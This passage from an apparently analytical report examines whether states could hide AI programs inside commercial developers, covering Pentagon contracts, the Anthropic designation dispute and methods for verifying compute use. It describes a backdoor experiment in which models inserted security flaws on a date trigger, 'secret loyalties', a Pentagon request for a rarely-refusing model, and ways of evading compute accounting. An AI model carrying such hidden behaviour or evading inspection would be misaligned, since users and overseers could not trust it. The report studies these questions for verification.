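In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to run their technology on its classified networks. In a letter asking the defense secretary for the terms, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

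Anthropic was not among them because the Pentagon wanted its AI model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would let it keep the company out of military contracts.

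The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California struck down one version, made under one procurement law, as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld another version, made under a second law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as not requiring bad intent by the company. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Civilian agencies can still buy Claude under an agreement announced in October.

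This dispute became public because a company refused the Pentagon's terms. Much less is public about the Pentagon's deals with companies that accepted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained only by suing. The documents show a closer relationship than a sale of software. The companies and the Pentagon agreed to brief each other, and a later amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work alongside military units.

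Some customers also get models that the public cannot use. Anthropic supplied the government with a version called ClaudeGov. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has also released Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, only to selected organizations for defensive work.

China's military has asked for commercial models by name in its procurement notices. Two committees of the US House of Representatives collected examples, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes:

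- In October 2024 a notice asked for the GLM models of the Beijing company Zhipu to run on a military office network.
- In May 2026 a request for comments named models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had to work without internet access.
- In July 2026 a notice specified DeepSeek for a training facility for cyber operations and asked for support for "intelligent attack".

These are only requests to buy, and the committees cited no real operation in which Chinese forces had used DeepSeek.

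### Four things a state might hide

With so much already public, "secret AI program" could mean several things. A state might hide:

1. that it is a customer of the developer;
2. what it uses the developer's model for;
3. a separate model or training run;
4. undisclosed behavior in a model that everyone uses.

**The customer.** A military can use an open-weight model without being the developer's customer, because anyone can download the numerical values the model learned in training and run it on their own machines. This weakens the evidence against some Chinese companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote in January that DeepSeek's "true nature" had become clear, citing among other things reports that Chinese military bodies had begun using its models. But those bodies could have used the models without the company's help.

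The same standard would also incriminate American companies. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). That does not show that either company was working for China's military. To show that the military was a hidden customer, an analyst would need evidence of a payment, a contract or technical help from the developer.

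Governments already keep their use of commercial AI secret on a large scale. Warren complained that the Defense Department had told Congress little about its contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. Even the developer may not know how its tools are used. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

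This kind of secrecy is more like that of a closed military base than that of Biopreparat, because the company does not claim to be free of military work and the customer's name is public. A lawful contract could still hide an unlawful use, and an outsider who knows only that the contract exists could not detect it.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports the nearest thing to evidence of a separate military model. The released contract papers included an OpenAI document with a clause requesting a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a military request. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the company rejected the clause.

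The records conflict on whether the released contract was the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document it received was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then hours later said to disregard that. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to a contract version with the same number, but does not prove that the released text was that version. The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon asked for such a model. Whether the Pentagon got one is unresolved, and even if it did, the model would have been provided under a secret term of a publicly known contract.

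Secretly training a model from scratch would take far more computing than adjusting how often an existing one refuses requests. There is no public evidence of such a training run.

Researchers have shown that a developer could build hidden behavior into a model. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behavior failed. The paper distinguishes this kind of trigger from a "secret loyalty", where the model favors one person or organization whenever it can.

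Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes governments as a possible source of secret loyalties but identifies the leaders of AI companies as the greatest risk. Both publications rely on laboratory demonstrations, which show that the method is feasible but provide little evidence of how often anyone has used it.

In the Anthropic case, the government feared the developer. The D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The government gave up its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov once it was in place, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A state that wanted hidden behavior in a public model could also introduce it during training or through updates, with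 the developer's cooperation or through someone inside the company.

Some AI behavior that serves a state is openly required. Chinese regulations require generative AI to follow "core socialist values", according to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026). A foreign user may not know that a model censors its answers, but the rule requiring it is published.

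### Why it could be done

Civilian and military work overlap even more in AI than they did in biology. Iraq had to make minor adjustments to a vaccine plant before it could produce botulinum toxin there. A model that finds flaws in software can find them for a defender or an attacker, with the same chips and engineers. Unlike a plant that makes a biological agent, the developer would have no dangerous material to store.

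Outsiders also cannot see how a developer uses its research computing. An unreleased model is not in itself a sign of a secret program, because developers have good reasons to keep their strongest models private. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and other Chinese developers have also scaled back the offensive abilities of recent models. A more capable internal version could therefore result from a safety decision.

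Secret state funding would be hard to notice inside a large AI developer. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A $200 million contract is about a quarter of one percent of that. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), citing an investigation by *Wired*, reports that the Pentagon can award up to $500 million under a single contract of a special type without notifying Congress, which would be about 0.6 percent of what Anthropic raised. A large training run might cost more than $500 million, but a small team working with an existing model would not.

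The law can also keep people quiet. American employees who work on classified contracts face prosecution if they disclose classified information. The FBI can demand certain customer records in a national security letter and forbid the company to disclose the demand. Under Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, if a company cooperates with an agency on a national security matter, the agency's head can, with presidential authority, excuse it in writing from the usual duties to keep accurate books and accounting controls. The agency must send a yearly summary of such directives to the congressional intelligence committees, so a few legislators could learn of the arrangement.

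China's law is broader than the American provisions, none of which clearly lets the government order a company to train a model in secret. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to protect the secrets they learn from it. A company that had received a request could not safely say so, though the law is not evidence that any particular company has received one.

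A government may not need to order a company to cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the US executive branch controls chip export licenses, antitrust enforcement and security approvals, all of which matter to AI companies, and argues that a company in this position learns to anticipate what officials want. The designation of Anthropic gives other companies a reason to do the same. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the ruling would let an administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

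Yahoo's email service offers a partial precedent. In 2016 Reuters reported, citing former employees, that Yahoo had secretly built software to scan its customers' incoming email in response to a classified US government demand. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the former employees were right, a state got a company to add a hidden function to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Why it would be difficult, and often pointless

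The Yahoo story also shows how such a secret can fail. According to the former employees, the company's own security team found the software within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. A developer's security staff look for unexplained access and code, so a state would have to let some of them in on the secret or keep them away from it. Soviet managers could rely on the KGB to control an institute's documents and communications, but an American company has no such service.

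AI staff can also leave for a competitor, and some object to military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract. Details of classified work also leak. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* summarizes a BBC report in which former officials and contractors anonymously described the military's continued use of Claude in operations related to Iran.

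This argument is weaker than it was in 2018. Google has since dropped its ban on weapons work, and the large contracts of 2025 and 2026 went ahead. The protest at Google also involved ordinary employees who found out what their company was doing, while the people running a secret project would presumably select staff who approved of it. At Vektor, the Soviet virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know its real purpose. It is uncertain whether a developer could run a useful program with so few people, though this becomes easier as AI systems do more of the engineering.

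If the developer rented its computing, the provider would be a further risk to secrecy, because it would see an unexplained block of machines in use, though not necessarily what they were doing. This may not matter much for an American program. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle are among the eight companies with agreements for classified networks, so the most likely providers already have arrangements for keeping the government's secrets. A state that used a foreign provider would be taking a much greater risk.

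Investors are a weaker check. A listed company must publish accounts and explain large changes in spending, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. But the accounts show totals, and a project costing a fraction of one percent of the company's funds would not change them enough to raise questions.

The best argument against a secret program is that states can usually get what they want with an ordinary contract. The United States announced its agreements with developers and kept the details classified. When Anthropic refused its terms, the government publicly punished the company and bought from its competitors. It did not need a hidden arrangement, because several companies could supply a similar model. This reasoning applies to lawful military uses that the government is willing to defend in public, but much less to uses that would be illegal or cause a scandal, such as watching political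 opponents.

### What the suspected cases amount to

The strongest specific allegation concerns Zhipu. The two House committees reported that people associated with a cyber intelligence unit of the Chinese military had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. According to IANS, their report does not explain what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have come to buy a model, check its security or direct secret work. The committees' chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, which gave them a reason to present the visits as serious.

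| Allegation | What the evidence shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu has a channel to a military cyber unit | reported visits to its headquarters | what the visitors discussed |
| DeepSeek is part of China's military effort | military notices that name its models | proof that the company took part |
| Alibaba contributes to China's military | ties to government bodies and compliance with state rules | agreement on whether these count as military ties |
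| OpenAI agreed to a model that rarely refuses | a contract document with that clause | proof that it was the signed version |

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, expanded in June 2026, included Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Alibaba sued and denied any affiliation with the Chinese military. Global Voices reports that the Pentagon's case rests partly on Alibaba's links to a government ministry and to the body that supervises state-owned firms. Alibaba replied that every company in China has to obey Chinese regulations, which is a fair objection to some of the evidence. As with BIETA, it is more useful to ask whether particular managers, staff or funds connect the company to the military.

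None of the four allegations establishes that a hidden program exists. The nearest confirmed parallel is i-Soon, a commercial technology company whose leaked files proved that it had undisclosed state clients. However, i-Soon sold hacking services and did not develop advanced AI models.

### Who a state would be hiding from

The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat because it had signed a treaty that banned the work, and Israel hid Dimona because the United States could have pressed Israel's supplier to stop. A state that wants powerful AI in 2026 usually has neither reason to hide its program.

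No treaty now in force limits how capable a model a state may train. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defense, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Older treaties still apply to what a state does with AI, so using a model to develop a biological weapon would break the Biological Weapons Convention.

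Domestic limits are also weak. Warren notes that no US law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. A Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can change it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. Such terms bind only that supplier's customer, and only while the contract lasts.

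| Program | Cost of being open | Could the state do the work openly? |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | admitting a treaty violation | no |
| Dimona | American pressure on Israel and its supplier | legally yes, at political risk |
| American military AI in 2026 | criticism at home | yes, and it mostly does |
| Chinese military AI at a company that exports | American penalties and lost foreign business | yes in China, at a cost abroad |

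The Chinese case most resembles Dimona. A company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is excluded from the department's supply chain and faces a higher risk of further sanctions. This discourages companies from working with China's military, but it also gives a Chinese developer that wants foreign customers or American chips a reason to conceal such work, which an American developer can advertise. A denial is therefore less informative, because companies that do military work and companies that don't would both issue one.

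China could also reduce what outsiders can see for its own reasons. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. If the best Chinese models can no longer be downloaded, the military will have to get them from the developers. That would leave contracts and staff contacts for outsiders to find, whereas until now the military has only needed to download the models.

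### How a slowdown agreement would change the incentive

If the leading states agreed not to train models above a certain size, a secret model above that limit would be worth more than it is today, because rivals would have stopped building them. A state that broke the agreement could no longer contract for the work openly without admitting that it was cheating. A commercial developer would become an attractive place to hide the work, because it would still own large numbers of chips and have a legitimate reason to run them day and night for its customers.

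The Soviet case is a reason not to blame such an agreement for the program itself. The Soviet leadership ordered the expansion of its biological weapons work in 1971, before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The treaty then gave it a strong reason to keep the work secret.

Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the chance of getting caught. Let G be what a state gains from a secret model if nobody finds it, L what it loses if somebody does, and p the chance that others find it in time. The state gains on average by cheating when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, or equivalently when p is less than G ÷ (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, deterrence requires at least a 50 percent chance of detection. If the gain is four times the loss, it requires 80 percent. An agreement that slowed everyone else down would raise G, so it would need better detection or heavier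 penalties than one covering a less valuable technology.

Exposing a secret program in time is the hard part. The six hidden programs dated earlier in this report took a median of 18 years to confirm, and American officials took three years even to suspect Dimona. If detection were that slow, a two-year slowdown would end before the program was exposed.

Much would also depend on what the agreement banned. If it prohibited only military training runs, inspectors would have to judge purpose, as they must for biological agents, and a civilian developer would be good cover. If it limited every large run, whoever ordered it, finding an undeclared one would be enough to show a violation. The NPT treats undeclared plants that handle nuclear material the same way. A state could still hide a run inside a company, but it could no longer defend the run as commercial work.

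A state could also obey a limit on training for years while keeping its chips and engineers, then withdraw and quickly train a large model, much as an NPT member can enrich uranium under inspection and later withdraw. Another problem is that companies might resist inspections. Pfizer's objections to Russian visits helped turn the United States against a verification protocol for biological weapons. Caroline Zier, who leads national security initiatives at OpenAI, has already warned American negotiators to weigh what they share with China against "what information you are able to expect in return".

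## Telling commercial AI work from a state program

Most of the earlier tests look for a mismatch between an institution's declared purpose and what it has or does. They work less well on a commercial AI developer, because its declared purpose can explain almost any number of chips or amount of electricity, and most kinds of research. Tests that rely on people and records carry over to AI better than tests that rely on buildings and samples.

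### Who sets the tasks

Ownership is easy to check at a listed American company. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes who controls it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. But a government could give Anthropic a secret task without changing any of this, since the task would need only the consent of a few executives.

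The better question is therefore who assigns the work, as it was at Biopreparat, and managers' backgrounds are again a place to start. But a developer that openly sells to the Pentagon needs people who understand the customer, so a former intelligence officer on its staff is weak evidence of a state program. The same hire would be stronger evidence at a company that denies doing any military work.

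### What a data center looks like from outside

Comparing a site with its declared purpose barely works for AI, because the same chips, racks and cooling equipment can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or run a military project.

Satellite images can show that a building is a data center and roughly how large it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce agreements on AI, explains that cooling equipment makes data centers recognizable. A 10-megawatt facility can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but may need a large array of cooling towers, which few buildings that small have. Such a facility holds roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a chip model that analysts use as a unit for counting other chips. One automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that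 size. A facility with 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The Dimona site was larger than a research reactor needs, which cast doubt on its declared purpose. Size is less useful as evidence against an AI developer, because its needs have no such limit. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. With growth that fast, an analyst who had judged any one building too big for OpenAI's business would soon have been wrong.

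The owner of a data center may not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and SpaceX leases some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### How much could fit inside the research budget

UNSCOM could show that Iraq had bought too much growth medium because the inspectors knew roughly how much the country's hospitals used. To do the same for an AI developer, an analyst has to know what the developer uses its computing for. Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI used its computing in 2024, based on press reports of documents the company had given investors.

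| Use of computing, OpenAI, 2024 | Cost | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | revenue of about $3.7 billion |
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | the models themselves |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | almost nothing |

The research costs in the last row are the least explained and make up about two-thirds of the total. They could also conceal more spending on a hidden project than any other row.

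GPT-4.5, a very large model for its time, gives an idea of how much a serious project would need. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With figures near the middle of those ranges:

- 65,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours = about 187 million chip-hours
- 187 million chip-hours × $2 = about $374 million

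A secret run of that size would have taken about 8 percent of the $4.5 billion. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had more computing power in which to hide one. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, split roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If final runs again took a tenth of the research half, about 780,000 were left for other research. A cluster the size of GPT-4.5's would have been 5 to 13 percent of that.

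Other large developers are no easier to check. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The same $374 million run would be about 6 percent of that $5.93 billion. Anthropic says it manages its computing as one shared resource and does not disclose how it divides that resource. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, so a project of fixed size is getting easier to overlook.

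A smaller company has less room to hide a military project. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) covers two Chinese developers that published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong. One of them, Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, spent $216 million on research computing in a year, counting only payments to outside providers. Final training runs took 12.3 percent of that, and the remaining $189 million is about half the cost of one run like GPT-4.5's. If China's military did have a secret project inside Zhipu then, it was much smaller than a run like GPT-4.5's, or it used machines outside these accounts.

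With present estimates, an analyst probably could not spot a hidden project by noticing that a company's final training runs took an unusually small share of its research computing budget. The other company, MiniMax, spent $141 million on research computing, and Denain and Wu estimate that training one of its video models cost between $5 million and $51 million. That range alone spans about a third of the budget. Their estimates also leave out models trained for particular customers and never released, which would include a state's model. They expect the omission to have little effect, because such models are probably lightly modified versions of public ones.

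These percentages show how much an outsider could overlook, and a company's own staff would overlook less. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so a team that lost 5 percent of the chips would ask where they had gone. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a project that ran its chips efficiently could make do with less money.

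Tracing purchases also works only partly for AI. Anthropic has named deals with at least eight suppliers, which Tom's Hardware adds up to roughly $800 billion, and an extra 65,000 chips would not stand out among them. Cloud providers' records of which customer used which chips, and when, would be more useful because the suspect doesn't control them, although a foreign analyst would have trouble getting them.

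### No uranium particle

Nobody has shown that AI work leaves an equivalent of the uranium dust that exposed Iran's tests at Kalaye Electric. When a chip starts a new job, it overwrites the memory that the previous job used. The surviving evidence is in files, such as logs and the trained model, which the operator can copy, encrypt or delete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than nuclear material or even machines for making DNA.

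A model's answers may be the closest thing to a physical trace. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could mean that the company trained it on Claude's output or that its training data included web pages written by Claude. They give the finding little weight. The highly enriched particles found in Iran were similarly ambiguous. Outsiders also could not run this test on a secret model, because only its owners could query it.

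Visits still have some use, because visitors could count the chips and compare the total with what the company had declared. Letting them choose which rooms to see and return later would help, as it would have at Dimona. But visitors who arrive after a job has finished cannot identify it by wiping surfaces for traces, so somebody has to record the work while it is happening.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Outsiders can see the broad shape of another state's investment in chips and power, but without that state's cooperation they cannot reliably learn what it computes.

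### Proposals for checking AI work

Researchers published several detailed plans for such cooperation in 2025 and 2026. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking a developer's declared uses and looking for undeclared ones. Undeclared work could take place in a known data center or a hidden one.

Inspectors can use **compute accounting** to look for undeclared work in a known data center. They estimate how much computing the site did, for example from power meters, and subtract what the declared jobs needed. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 6.5 million, the other 700,000 could have run about 970 chips all month on undeclared work.

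The developer can close the gap by overstating how much chip time its declared jobs needed. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training reaches 15 to 35 percent of a chip's theoretical maximum. If a developer claims 15 percent for a job that reached 30, the job took half the declared time, and the other half is free for hidden work. The power meters would show nothing odd, because the chips were busy throughout. Inspectors would need their own estimate of how efficiently each job could run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

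*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording the data traffic in and out of a cluster. The inspectors keep only a hash of the traffic, a short code that identifies data without revealing it. The developer must later show that its declared jobs match the recorded codes, and traffic that matches no declared job would point to undeclared work. This method relies less on estimating efficiency, but it works only where someone has installed the recorder.

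**Checks on declared uses** test whether a job was what the developer said it was. Inspectors might rerun part of a training run to see whether they get the same result, or test the finished model. These checks would catch a developer that declared a false job to hide the real one, but not one that truthfully declared a training run and left out who had ordered it.

Most of the plans don't try to judge purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but they think nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. They propose instead to check that chips are not doing large training runs, and to exempt computing too small to support one. A state that only wants to adapt an existing model, perhaps so that it refuses fewer requests, could stay below such a limit. Of the eight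 proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one sets a numerical limit on further training of a finished model, at 10²³ arithmetic operations. Reaching that limit would take about 112,000 hours on one H100 chip running at a quarter of its maximum speed, or a month on 156 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $225,000.

**The search for undeclared data centers** uses satellites, power records, chip sales and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A state might succeed in hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They consider this search the weakest part of enforcement because it gets harder as dangerous models need fewer chips.

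Searching for hidden sites does not help detect a state project inside a declared company, because the company's buildings are already known. Better searching could even make companies more attractive as cover, since a state that could not hide a new site would have more reason to use an existing one.

| Measure | State project inside a declared company | Secret site |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | catches undeclared work larger than the error in the estimate | no |
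| Traffic fingerprints | catch undeclared work where a recorder is in place | no |
| Checks on declared uses | catch a false description of a job, but not a hidden customer | no |
| Satellite and power searches | no | mostly above 10 megawatts, if nobody is hiding it |
| Tracking chips from the factory | only if chips go missing | yes, for new chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | yes | yes |

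None of the technical measures is ready to use on a reluctant state. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could always shut down a monitored site as a last resort. That would stop a hidden project along with all the company's other work, so a government would need strong evidence before asking for it.

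### Insiders

Insider testimony carries over best to AI, because an employee can know things that meters and photographs don't show. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, and say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If, hypothetically, each person who knew had a 1 percent chance each year of telling an outsider, a project with 30 such people would have a 26 percent chance of exposure in a year, and one with 300 would have a 95 percent chance. A careful employer would lower these chances by choosing people less likely to talk.

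Access would probably be the hardest of the four checks on a defector's account for an AI engineer to pass, because the engineer may know exactly what a model does without knowing who wanted it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer on a government project. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

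The European Union's whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the EU AI Act. But the directive leaves national laws on classified information in place, and the AI Act does not apply to purely military systems.

For classified work, American law provides a narrower route. It protects contractors' employees who take a concern to an inspector general or, by a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees, but it does not protect anyone who gives classified information to a newspaper. A report through one of these channels might end an unlawful project without the public ever learning that it existed.

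A secret program may also be legal, and many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a June 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that concerned them.

AI companies have not kept their business secrets very well. Journalists saw documents meant for investors and reported OpenAI's spending on training and research, and Epoch AI similarly used press reports about Anthropic's finances for 2025. In May 2024 the press also revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticize it. OpenAI then dropped the threat. Baker and colleagues count the suppression of whistleblowers among the failings of leading AI companies.

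But many people knew these secrets, including investors and former staff who had no security clearance to lose, and none of the secrets involved a small classified project. They are good evidence that a developer could not hide its total spending for long, but weak evidence that it could not hide what thirty people were doing with a few percent of that spending.

### Signs worth tracking

Each sign below has an innocent explanation, which is often more likely than a hidden state program. An analyst can weigh these signs the same way as those in the worked probability example.

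| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Research computing grows much faster than a company's releases and revenue can explain, while it tells customers it is short of chips | experiments cost more each year, and companies order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead |
| A cloud provider or the developer's own security staff cannot see into one block of chips | an announced classified contract, or protection of a new model against theft |
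| Experienced researchers move to a team that nobody will describe | commercial secrecy before a product launch |
| State money arrives without a product, a contract notice or a named customer | a subsidy, or a lawful purchase with classified terms |
| A developer accepts outside checks at most of its sites but refuses them at one | a customer's confidentiality terms |
| A manager's earlier career was in a military or intelligence unit, and the company left it out of his biography | privacy, or fear of foreign sanctions |

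How much these signs matter depends on what the company has said about itself. A sealed block of chips is expected at a developer with a published agreement to run its models on classified networks, but it would need explaining at a developer that tells foreign customers it does no military work. The cloud provider's billing records would be a good place to look for an explanation.
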